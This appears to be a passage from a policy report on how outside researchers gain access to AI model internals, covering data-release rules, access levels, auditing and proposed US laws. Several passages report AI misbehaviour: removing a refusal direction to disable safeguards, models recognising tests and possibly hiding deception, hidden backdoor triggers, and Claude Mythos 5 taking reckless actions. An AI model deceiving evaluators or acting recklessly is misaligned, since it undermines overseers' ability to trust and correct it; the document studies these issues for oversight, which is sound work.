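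Much of the growth came from lower-ranked universities and poorer countries. Newcomer papers, which had no author who had used Landsat in the expensive years, were the first to use it to study 3,982 places, compared with 1,965 for papers with at least one experienced author. Even after adjusting for the larger number of newcomer papers, a newcomer paper was 15% more likely to cover a new place. Newcomer papers also used more words that had not appeared in earlier Landsat abstracts, 2.49 per paper compared with 1.73. Some of these words came from research on a freshwater snail that spreads disease in China, which Western scientists might never have thought to study from space.

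The link between access and the number of papers is fairly secure, because the comparison between cloudy and clear places rules out many other explanations. Nagaraj and colleagues describe their results on new places and topics as descriptive, not causal. Science was expanding quickly in China and elsewhere at the time, so some newcomers might have arrived anyway.

Landsat is also weak evidence about delays, because a scientist who can't afford an image may never get it, while one who faces an embargo gets it a year later. The comparison works better for groups without GPUs. For a researcher in Nairobi who can't run Llama 405B, free activations for Swahili text would be much like a free satellite image. Getting them at all would matter far more than getting them in March rather than the following January.

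Restrictions can also change which questions researchers ask when they already have some access. DuPont controlled the patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two techniques for engineering mice. Until the late 1990s, academics needed costly licences to use these mice and had to report their progress to the company every year. Agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. The agreements did not cover mice made with the more common knock-out technique, so economists could use those mice for comparison.

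The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) summarises the resulting study by Fiona Murray and four colleagues. They linked 2,171 engineered mice to the papers that first described them, then tracked the papers that cited those. After the agreements, most of the extra citations for the Cre-lox and Onco mice came from new researchers at new institutions. The citing papers also contained more keywords that had not been connected with the mouse before, while new keywords for knock-out mice continued to decline.

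*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the study, found that lifting restrictions on two kinds of mice increased the type of research each restriction had made difficult. Laboratories had struggled to get Cre-lox mice at all, and basic research with them grew once the restriction was lifted. Laboratories could already get Onco mice but needed a separate licence as they moved towards applications. When that restriction was lifted, applied research grew.

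The agreements did not seem to reduce the number of new Cre-lox and Onco mice, but this is weak evidence that scientists would keep producing data without an exclusive period. DuPont lost control over the mice, whereas ending an exclusive period would take exclusive use of the data away from the researchers who produced it. The study is much better evidence about terms of use. If a platform released a trained sparse autoencoder but required users to get permission for each new purpose, the mouse results suggest that people with unusual ideas would be the first to give up.

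### What could an interpretability platform release?

A telescope produces images and spectra, while an interpretability project produces several kinds of material, each useful to other people for different reasons.

| Material | What others could do with it | What it would take to recreate it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment code and prompts | Repeat the experiment or try it on another model | Little computing, but a good deal of guesswork |
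| Saved activations | Train probes without running the model | Minutes for a few prompts, days for a billion tokens |
| A trained sparse autoencoder | Look for many different concepts | About three days on eight H200 GPUs for one layer of Llama 405B |
| Failed attempts | Avoid the same dead end | The same work, by people who don't know it failed |
| Usage logs | See which models and methods people choose | Impossible, because only the operator has them |

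Code and prompts are small, and other researchers need them to check a result. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) present a tool for building interpretability experiments and use it to repeat two well-known studies. One is a study of how GPT-2 small works out that, if Mary and John are in a shop and John hands over a drink, the drink goes to Mary. The original study identified three attention heads that supply the name "Mary". When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced each head's output with one from an altered prompt, the same three heads had the strongest effects. But replacing all three with their average output barely changed the model's preference for the right name, from 3.484 to 3.520. The heads contribute to the answer, but this test doesn't show that the model needs them.

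The other study looked for a direction in Llama-2-13B's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Adding this direction to false statements had almost the same effect as in the original study, 0.88 compared with 0.85 on a scale where 1 closes the whole gap between the two kinds of statement. But in a separate comparison of how accurately probes told true from false, one pair of results differed by more than 10 percentage points, a discrepancy that could only be found by rerunning the experiment.

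Researchers have the least reason to publish failed attempts. The Protein Data Bank releases a deposited structure after a year even if the team has given up on the paper. Without such a rule, most of the structural genomics groups' work would be invisible, since about 80% of it never reaches a journal. An interpretability platform could likewise release the code of finished experiments after a fixed period unless the user objected. Much of the code would be untidy and some of it wrong, but a group planning a long sweep could find out whether someone had already tried it.

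Logs are more sensitive. If they showed that a particular group had run 1,260 patches on Llama 405B with prompts that resemble safety tests, its rivals would know what it was working on. Monthly totals for each model and type of experiment would reveal much less while still showing which models people use.

The existing platforms leave most of these choices to their users. Neither NDIF nor the European pilot seems to have published a deadline for releasing code or results, or a rule on how long the server keeps them. In effect, users have an exclusive period with no end. This protects newcomers who work slowly, but nothing becomes public unless the user chooses to release it.

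### Published autoencoders as archives

Interpretability already has something like Hubble's archive. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Anyone can explore the autoencoders on Neuronpedia. DeepMind has already paid for the training, so a student with a laptop can start looking for concepts in a model straight away.

Bayat Makou and colleagues give an example of how such a collection can determine which model people study. Anthropic's 2024 work on steering a model with its autoencoder features inspired their third demonstration. Anthropic had used Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights outsiders can't download. Bayat Makou and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope instead. They fed the model six sentences about California, picked a feature that responded to the word, and added the corresponding direction to the model's activations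 as it generated text. They acknowledge that this is not a reproduction, because the model, autoencoder, concept and type of intervention all differ.

One demonstration can't show how strongly published autoencoders attract research. The papers on Gemma and Llama models described earlier also suggest that they attract it, but researchers might have chosen those models anyway because they are capable and easy to run. A better test would follow the mouse study by checking whether papers on a model increase after someone publishes autoencoders for it, compared with the trend for similar models that have none. Gemma 2 2B couldn't be used for this test because Google released the model and Gemma Scope on the same day.

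If the attraction is real, whoever trains the autoencoders strongly influences what others study, through both the choice of model and the training text. An autoencoder trained mostly on web pages may have no clear feature for recognising a safety test, because web pages seldom contain safety tests. A researcher who searched it and found nothing could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the idea. Hubble's archive has gaps too, but astronomers can see which parts of the sky the telescope has never observed.

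Archives of this kind also become outdated faster than astronomical ones. A 1995 image of a distant galaxy is still a good image of that galaxy. Autoencoders for a 2024 model also remain accurate, but fewer people will care about that model each year. Researchers who keep studying it because the tools are free may be studying behaviour that newer models no longer show.

### Reasons to hold results back

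Fear of rivals justifies a short exclusive period for material that takes a lot of work to produce. A group that spends six months preparing data and training autoencoders for Llama 405B has a fair claim to use them first. The case for exclusivity is much weaker for a patching experiment that anyone could repeat in an afternoon. JWST takes nearly the opposite approach, releasing its largest data sets immediately because so many astronomers can use them. A platform could reasonably require immediate release from groups given far more than the ordinary quota, provided that applicants know this before they start.

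Misuse is a different kind of reason to restrict release, because the danger may not fade after a year. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that removing one direction from open chat models' activations could make them answer harmful requests. The finding matters for safety because it shows how fragile the models' refusals are, but anyone with the weights can also use it to switch those refusals off.

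Software researchers who find a security weakness often tell the manufacturer first and publish after about 90 days, to allow time for a repair. That works for a model that its developer hosts. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, but a delay still gives companies that run the model time to add other safeguards and gives the developer a chance to avoid the weakness in future models. Keeping the result secret for good would protect less than it seems to, because others can find the same weakness using the public weights, and defenders would not know to look for it.

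Publishing part of the material is sometimes enough. Researchers who discover how to suppress a model's awareness of being tested could publish the method and its measured effect, and share the test prompts only with people who want to check the result. Prompts posted on the open web could end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise the test. But someone has to decide who can legitimately ask for the prompts, and well-known groups will qualify more easily.

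Saved activations also raise a privacy problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method turns activations into readable text about what the model is processing. If a group studied a model using private conversations, releasing the activations could reveal some of what people had said. The group could safely release the code instead and let others run it on public text.

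## Who decides what outsiders may study inside closed commercial models?

Sharing code instead of activations helps only if other people can run the same model. For a closed model, they need the company's permission, and companies have rarely let outsiders see the internals. NDIF and the European pilot avoided this problem by hosting only open-weight models.

### Questions that open models can't settle

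A platform has to load a model's weights before anyone can study the model, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that these companies' commercial services return text but not activations or gradients. (A gradient measures how much the output would change if an internal value changed slightly.) In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, NDIF's director, Bau (2024), calls research on open models the project's first achievable goal and expects the same standards to support safety audits later.

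In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. Shared platforms can lag much further. The newest model on NDIF's June 2026 list was DeepSeek-R1, then 17 months old.

Researchers can study many safety questions on an old open model, but some questions concern a particular product. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it. Apollo worried that the model's low rate of deception might be due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic's staff could investigate this by subtracting the direction associated with tests from the model's activations.

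The same division of labour applies to the questions of whether a model about to go on sale has a hidden goal and whether its written reasoning matches what it computes. Outsiders can study these questions in DeepSeek-R1, but the answers may not hold for Claude. They can also read what a company publishes and object to it. The critic who wanted Anthropic to measure how much test awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour had no access to the model's internals, so he could not try the experiment himself.

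Closed models may already have changed what researchers study. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) report that interpretability research on reasoning models had concentrated on DeepSeek-R1, although OpenAI had released such models earlier. They blame OpenAI's refusal to give access to internals. This is plausible, since nobody outside the company could have run a patching experiment on those models. But they provide no count of papers, and they were asking the US government to fund NDIF, which Bau directs. The switch to R1 also may not have changed researchers' questions, because someone who wanted to know how models search for a solution could study that in R1 instead.

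### From structured access to levels of access

Structured access gives outsiders controlled use of a model, which can include its internals, without handing over the weights. Toby Shevlane set out the idea in 2022. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager reviewed the methods AI researchers use and called for interfaces that reveal more than commercial ones do. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than a model's inputs and outputs.

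A hidden trigger illustrates the argument for giving outside testers access to gradients. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular sequence of three tokens. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences, too many for testers to try. With gradients, they can look for changes to the prompt that push the model towards misbehaving, which is faster than guessing but may still fail.

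Even a little extra access can help. Suppose a model replies "Yes" to a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts on average. A tester who sees only text has a 37% chance of missing this in 1,000 attempts (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A tester who can see the model's probabilities can read the 0.001 probability of "Yes" after a single run. This works well for one-word answers, but a long answer has too many possible wordings for anyone to add up their probabilities.

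Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. The last column applies them to the question of whether a model recognises a test.

| Level | What evaluators can do | How they could study test recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the written reasoning | Compare the model's behaviour in realistic and artificial situations |
| Grey-box | See output probabilities and some activations, and train the model further on their own data | Train a probe to detect a test from the activations |
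| White-box | See and change all activations, and use gradients | Remove the direction associated with tests and measure the change in behaviour |

Anthropic's staff intervened on Sonnet 4.5 to test whether the information a probe finds affects the model's behavior. Only white-box access allows this intervention.

Researchers don't use labels for levels of model access consistently. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) class access to a model's written reasoning as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues class it as black-box. Under the first definition, a company could truthfully advertise grey-box access while sharing the model's written reasoning but none of its activations.

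The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves companies similar discretion. It calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to black-, grey- and white-box access respectively. On their reading, a company can follow best practice without sharing any internals. The Code is more specific about time. It sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations, while Sonnet 4.5's external testers had less than a quarter of that.

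### Can a company share internals and keep its weights?

Bau thinks a company could let outsiders study a closed model without giving them the weights. NDIF already keeps the weights on its server, and a company could run the same kind of service on its own computers or entrust the model to a neutral host. To prevent theft, the operator would limit downloads so tightly that copying the weights would use up all users' combined allowance for many months or years.

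A rough calculation supports him on this point. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. If all users together could download at most 5 GB a day, copying the weights would take at least 400 days, and the operator would have plenty of time to notice.

The same cap would influence which experiments people run. Downloading the scores from a patching sweep would use very little of it, but downloading a trained sparse autoencoder for one layer of Llama 405B would use nearly two days' allowance for the whole platform. The activations used to train it would take 18 years to download. Researchers could keep everything on the server, but they would then depend on the company for storage and computing time.

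Download limits do less to protect trade secrets, because even one complete activation reveals its size. In Llama 405B that is 16,384 numbers, and a company that keeps its model's design secret may not want to reveal the equivalent figure. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can sometimes work out such details from output probabilities alone. They also warn that activations and gradients could help an attacker reconstruct some of the weights. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

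Other industries handle such risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised visits, and Charnock and colleagues recommend the same for AI. These measures suit a dozen auditors better than thousands of users. They also make it harder to publish research. If a contract protects the number of layers in a model, a researcher may not be allowed to say which layer detects that the model is being tested, and other groups would struggle to check the finding.

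Cryptographers are working on tools that would let outsiders analyse a model or verify facts about it without seeing the sensitive parts. Charnock and colleagues consider these promising but say they need to become more efficient on large computations. Some secure computing systems also require everyone involved to be online at once.

The remaining objection is that outside access takes staff time and computing capacity. Someone at the company has to set up the safeguards, answer questions and watch the logs, and the people who know how are usually busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person for evaluators and standard terms, so that each project needn't be negotiated separately. A large experiment would also occupy GPUs that could serve paying customers. Bau expects companies to gain in return, because software developers would invest more in products built on models they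 can inspect and adjust. NDIF's June 2026 list included no closed models, so that prediction remains untested there.

### What outsiders have actually received

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest overview of outside testing, covering practice up to the end of 2025. They found that evaluators "rarely — if ever" received model internals. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that test models for AI companies, so they know the arrangements first-hand, but their employers would benefit if companies bought more audits.

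| Arrangement | Who decides on access | Internals | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models before release by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI | The company, which takes part voluntarily | None documented; some trials included written reasoning or internal documents | Contract terms rarely public |
| METR's and Apollo's pilot projects with companies | The company | None documented; some included written reasoning or versions without safety training | METR has published some details itself; contract terms rarely public |
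| Google DeepMind's external testers | The company | Not public | DeepMind usually doesn't name the testers, so it is unclear what they may discuss |

Access contracts are usually confidential, so people who aren't party to them can't easily tell whether a company has a formal veto over publication. Brundage and colleagues say that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Doctoral students need to publish, so not knowing whether they can might keep them away even if the company never blocked a paper.

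API credits pay for ordinary use of a model, in which a researcher's program sends it prompts and receives answers. OpenAI promised such credits for safety research through NAIRR, and Anthropic offered climate researchers the same kind of access to Claude. With enough credits, a group could run the 30,000 prompts needed to look for a rare behaviour, but it couldn't find out which part of the model produced that behaviour.

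Even ordinary prompting can be unreliable as a research method. Brundage and colleagues describe companies updating a model during an evaluation, or swapping in a compressed or weaker version during busy periods without telling the evaluators. Some set very low request limits. Companies often decline to promise not to train on the evaluators' prompts, which could spoil those prompts for later tests.

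Some outsiders have gone further by reviewing a company's own safety case. METR, for instance, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Such a review is a valuable check on the company's reasoning, but the reviewer starts from the questions the company has already asked.

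In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published list of commitments doesn't specify who may publish the results or whether auditors will see the models' internals, so a company could hire an auditor on time and show them only documents.

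### When the reviewer owns the product

A company that reviews proposals to study its own model has a stake in the results, because some could delay a release or drive customers away. STScI, which reviews proposals to use JWST, wants the telescope to produce important science, but it loses nothing if a galaxy turns out to be younger than expected.

A simple model shows how this could affect the choice of projects. Let q be the chance that a project finds a serious flaw. Let B be the benefit to the company of learning about the flaw, H the harm from publicity, and R the value of being able to report that outsiders found nothing. The project's expected value to the company is

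q(B − H) + (1 − q)R

Suppose B is 6, H is 10 and R is 2, in arbitrary units. A project with a 10% chance of finding a flaw is then worth 1.4 to the company, and one with a 60% chance is worth −1.6. The company would approve the first project and reject the second. An ordinary proposal panel might well do the reverse, because it looks for likely discoveries.

The publication terms can change this preference. If the researchers give the company time to repair the flaw before they publish, and this lowers H to 2, the first project is worth 2.2 and the second 3.2. A short, fixed delay could therefore lead the company to approve projects that probe more deeply. An open-ended right to delay would be riskier, because the company could use it as a veto.

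Companies don't always avoid bad news. Many pay security specialists to break into their systems, and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions. But Anthropic's staff chose that investigation and decided how to describe the result. Outsiders can't tell which other questions the company considered and dropped.

Aviation shows what can happen when a manufacturer has too much control over its own inspection. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated so much authority that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts for its 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Brundage and colleagues recount that 39% of those surveyed internally felt undue pressure from management. In the same survey, 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.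 That fear is closer to what this reference calls anticipation, where people who expect trouble may not raise a question at all.

Outside auditors can face similar pressure if they depend on the client's money. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could lose both sources of income if it upset Enron, and it sometimes audited work it had helped to design.

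The Boeing and Enron cases are evidence about whether people report problems, and we can only infer from them any effect on which research people propose. DuPont's engineered mice are more direct evidence, because new laboratories and topics appeared once the company relaxed its terms. But DuPont mainly had royalties at stake, while an AI company would be deciding on research that could show its main product to be unsafe. The AI company's control might therefore discourage more questions than DuPont's did.

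Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, set their own criteria and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. They also recommend standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The same rules could help academic researchers, but they wouldn't stop a company from turning down a project at the start.

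### Proposals to make access a legal duty

Most American AI law so far requires companies to disclose information, not to give outsiders access to their models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 has no robust requirement for outside verification, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group, which campaigns for stronger rules, expects this to limit enforcement to fairly obvious violations.

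Several federal proposals would go further, although none is law. The table shows who would examine the models.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations, with government approval required before release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Discussion draft |
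| Anthropic's proposal | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Draft circulated to lawmakers |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, that draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and put it in charge of a system of independent audits. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that members of Congress introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft appeared.

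The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the four. Its sponsors released an outline in November, and one of them, the Republican Celeste Maloy, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The tests would therefore cover models that outsiders normally can't examine. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they wouldn't begin until mid-2028.

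Government evaluators would not need a company's goodwill to be let in, but working on site would not guarantee them access to a model's internals. An evaluator who can only send prompts learns little more on site than from outside, so the law or CAISI's rules would have to specify what evaluators may inspect and change.

Experts disagree about whether the government should do this work itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five leading companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that agencies can hire and keep enough specialists, and they don't want one institution to control all oversight. For interpretability, the shortage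 of specialists may matter most, because few people know how to run these experiments on a very large model, and many of them work for AI companies.

Anthropic's proposal would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This rules out the crudest conflict of interest but doesn't remove Andersen's problem, because an evaluator who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to please the client.

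The draft would also shape what evaluators look for. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. Because of this duty, they would naturally spend most of their time on these dangers and less on whether a model flatters its users or encourages their delusions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now.

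Access for evaluators may do little for academic researchers. An evaluator usually checks a model against a standard that someone else has set. A researcher who wants to know how Claude represents other people's beliefs has no such standard and would probably still have to ask Anthropic for permission. Bau and colleagues' 2025 proposal addresses academic researchers more directly by asking the US government to develop a technical standard for secure access to model internals and to reserve computing time for interpretability researchers. A common technical standard would make it easier for companies to grant access, but they could still refuse unless the government also made access compulsory.

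## Where does the comparison with telescopes fail?

The comparison with telescopes is weaker for NDIF and the European pilot, which host models that anyone can download, than for closed models. If NDIF refused a project on Llama 405B, the researchers could rent GPUs and run the same experiment on an identical copy. The comparison holds fairly well for closed models, because a researcher whom Anthropic turns away can't get Claude's weights anywhere else, just as an astronomer whom STScI turns away can't build a second JWST.

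### What a month with Llama 405B costs

A server with eight H200 GPUs can hold the model's 810 GB of weights. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* puts such a server at $47.76 to $54.92 an hour in the United States, before a price update due in October 2026. Over 30 days, or 720 hours, that comes to

720 × $47.76 ≈ $34,400

720 × $54.92 ≈ $39,500

The price has probably risen since. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the company keeps current, lists AWS's hourly price for eight H100s, an older GPU, as $41.53 before the update and $47.76 by 11 October. If H200 prices rose by the same 15%, the month would cost between $39,500 and $45,500.

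Other suppliers may charge less. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a median of about $3.39 an hour for one H100, though the article appears on the site of Akash, which rents out GPUs. The first three rows of the table use that median. The last row uses AWS's price for eight B300s, newer GPUs with more than 2,000 GB of memory combined.

| Model | GPUs | Cost of 30 days |
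|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B at 2 bytes per parameter | 2 H100s | $4,900 |
| Llama 405B at 1 byte | 8 H100s | $19,500 |
| Llama 405B at 2 bytes | 16 H100s | $39,100 |
| Kimi K3 at half a byte | 8 B300s | $80,900 |

Few experiments need a whole month. AWS sells its blocks for fixed periods from one day to several weeks, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. At the lower of the two H200 prices, a day costs about $1,150 and is more than enough for the sweep of 1,260 patched runs. Training a sparse autoencoder on one layer for three days costs about $3,400.

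### Who is bound by a platform's rules?

A refused group can carry on only if it has the money, can find the GPUs and knows how to use them. GPUs are sometimes hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026. AWS had already raised the price of its cheaper H200 server from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, and it later charged $47.76. A budget that paid for a month on that server at the original price now pays for about three weeks.

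Engineering skill can affect the cost of an experiment more than the hourly price of GPUs does. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the company's run on Kimi K2 Thinking took six hours on ten servers with eight GPUs each, while a more naive approach would have taken closer to a week. Goodfire doesn't name the GPUs, but at AWS's H200 price the six hours would cost about $2,900 and the week about $80,000. A group that can afford the hourly price might still be unable to afford the experiment if it lacks engineers who can make the run that efficient.

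The rules of a platform for open models therefore restrict students, newcomers and groups without grants much more than they restrict companies or large laboratories. They also matter more for Llama 405B than for an 8-billion-parameter model, which anyone with one good GPU can run.

The effect of a refusal is harder to measure when rejected groups can do the work elsewhere. Suppose a platform rejects ten projects and six of the groups rent GPUs for a few days instead. The rejections have stopped four projects, all from groups with little money. Someone using only the platform's records would overestimate how much the rejections changed the field's research questions, and could miss that they mainly changed who could work on them.

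### One more experiment costs very little

An hour of JWST time normally serves one main observation. Astronomers can run a second instrument at the same time, and STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) lists one project that received 1,000 hours of this parallel observing. But the second instrument can observe only what happens to lie beside the main target.

Users of a shared model can each ask it something different. When a model processes a short prompt, the GPUs spend most of their time reading the weights from memory. An H200 reads about 4,800 GB a second, so eight of them read Llama 405B's weights in

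810 ÷ (8 × 4,800) ≈ 0.021 seconds

A short prompt takes at least as long as the GPUs need to read the model's weights. Processing several users' short prompts together takes barely longer, because the GPUs read the weights once for all of them.

At that speed, the sweep of 1,260 runs would take 27 seconds even if the server ran them one after another, and would use about 35 cents of GPU time. Real software is slower, but at a twentieth of that speed the sweep would still cost about $7, less than paying someone to review a proposal for it. Review makes much more sense for JWST, where even the smallest class of observing projects, those of up to 20 hours, received an average of 10.6 hours each in Cycle 5.

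A larger job, such as training an autoencoder for three days, slows down everyone else on the node. Loading a model can shut out users who need a different one, since NDIF's H200 node can't hold both Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1 at their usual precisions. The comparison with telescopes is most useful here, because choosing which model to load is the closest thing a platform has to pointing one.

### Review takes longer than models stay new

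Proposals for JWST's Cycle 5 were due on 15 October 2025, and observing began 259 days later, on 1 July 2026. A galaxy looks the same after that long, but the list of leading AI models changes. The table sets the first four months of STScI's calendar beside some of the model releases from those months.

| Date | Stage of JWST's review | Models released since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Proposals due | |
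| 12 November 2025 | Reviewers receive the proposals | Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5.1 |
| 9 January 2026 | Preliminary grades due | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 |
| 12 February 2026 | Last committee meeting ends | Claude Opus 4.6 |

At least seven leading models had therefore come out before the committees finished, and more followed before observing began. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026), a paper from that August, used Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Anthropic had released five versions of Opus in about nine months.

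A shared platform could host only the open-weight models on this list, but those change quickly too. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three weeks after JWST's deadline. Goodfire published its work on the model in February 2026, before JWST's applicants knew whether they had been successful.

Suppose an interpretability platform copied JWST's calendar, with one deadline a year and 8.5 months from deadline to first experiment. The wait would be 8.5 months for a model released just before the deadline, 20.5 months for one released just after it, and 14.5 months on average. Researchers studying how models in general represent places or grammar could accept that delay. Those who wanted to know whether a particular new model had a hidden goal would often get their answer after most people had stopped using the model. An annual review would push safety research towards questions that don't depend on the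 latest model, even if reviewers had no such preference.

This is an argument against slow review schedules. Review can be quick, and ACCESS usually decides on small requests within two weeks. Removing review would also not be enough to keep the models current, since ordinary NDIF users face no review and the newest model on NDIF's June 2026 list was still 17 months old.

Astronomers are better prepared for events they can't schedule, because a JWST team can apply in advance to observe something that hasn't happened yet, such as a stellar explosion. STScI then interrupts or rearranges the schedule when it happens. In Cycle 5, STScI accepted seven of 94 such proposals, including plans to observe an asteroid that threatens Earth and an object hitting Jupiter or Saturn. A team waiting for an unlikely event can ask to keep its approval beyond the year, according to STScI's *JWST New and Important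 Features*. An interpretability platform could likewise approve a study of test awareness in "the next open model with more than a trillion parameters" and start it within days of the release.

### Proposals that AI helps to write

Telescope committees developed their procedures when a proposal took an astronomer days or weeks to write. That effort limited the number of applications, and AI removes much of that work.

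STScI allows applicants to use generative AI but requires them to disclose any material it produced, along with the program's name and version, the date and time, and a short account of how they used it. STScI can disqualify a proposal that leaves this out. In Cycle 5, it received 2,930 submissions, issued five warnings and disqualified no proposals for breaking its AI rules. These figures cover only the breaches STScI noticed, so they don't show how many applicants used AI.

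Under another rule, STScI checks before review for proposals with nearly the same team, goals and targets, and it can reject all of them in serious cases. This stops one team from improving its odds by applying many times, but it would not stop fifty separate teams whose AI agents had arrived at the same idea.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on how varied such ideas are. Their system, Mechanist, uses AI agents to propose and run interpretability experiments. They had it generate 140 hypotheses in each of four fields, turned each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the average distance from the centre of the set:

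diversity = (1/n) × Σ ‖hᵢ − c‖

Here hᵢ is one hypothesis, c is the average of all n hypotheses, and a larger result means a wider range of ideas. When Wang and colleagues removed the system's database of 13,000 earlier studies, diversity fell and levelled off sooner. The levelling off means little, because an average settles as the sample grows, but the lower diversity suggests that the range of ideas depends on what the agent can read. Groups that use the same agent with the same sources may therefore send a platform very similar proposals, though nobody seems to have tested this.

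STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions each for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Even with this limit, the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 entries in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions.

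We can't tell how many papers there would have been without the limit. But a limit per author does little to control the total, since 333 people writing alone could produce 1,665 papers without breaking it. These were also finished papers. Proposals are shorter and easier to generate, so a platform that invited free applications might see a larger increase.

STOC also publishes every submission under its authors' names and requires a video in which one of them explains the work. This should discourage people from submitting papers they don't understand. But these rules conflict with anonymous review, which coincided with a large rise in first-time project leaders at Hubble. A platform could avoid the conflict by having its staff, rather than its reviewers, check that applicants can explain their proposals.

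ALMA's distributed review handles large numbers of proposals better than a fixed panel does, because each proposal adds a reviewer. At ten reviews per proposal, someone who used an agent to submit 20 proposals would have to write 200 reviews. But they could have the agent write the reviews too.

### Experiments that agents run

AI agents can now carry out interpretability experiments as well as propose them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 20 tasks each. In one task, an agent had to find which of 131,072 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B best represented Portuguese. It wrote test sentences, checked which features responded, and submitted one. Tan and colleagues then tested whether strengthening that feature made the model write in Portuguese.

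The best agent scored 66 overall, compared with 86 for features chosen by experts. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that responded to the right texts, but much worse at finding ones that changed what the model wrote. Some agents also misread their own results. For example, Claude Opus 5 chose a "Portuguese" feature that had responded more strongly to an English sentence (4.50) than to a Portuguese one (3.81).

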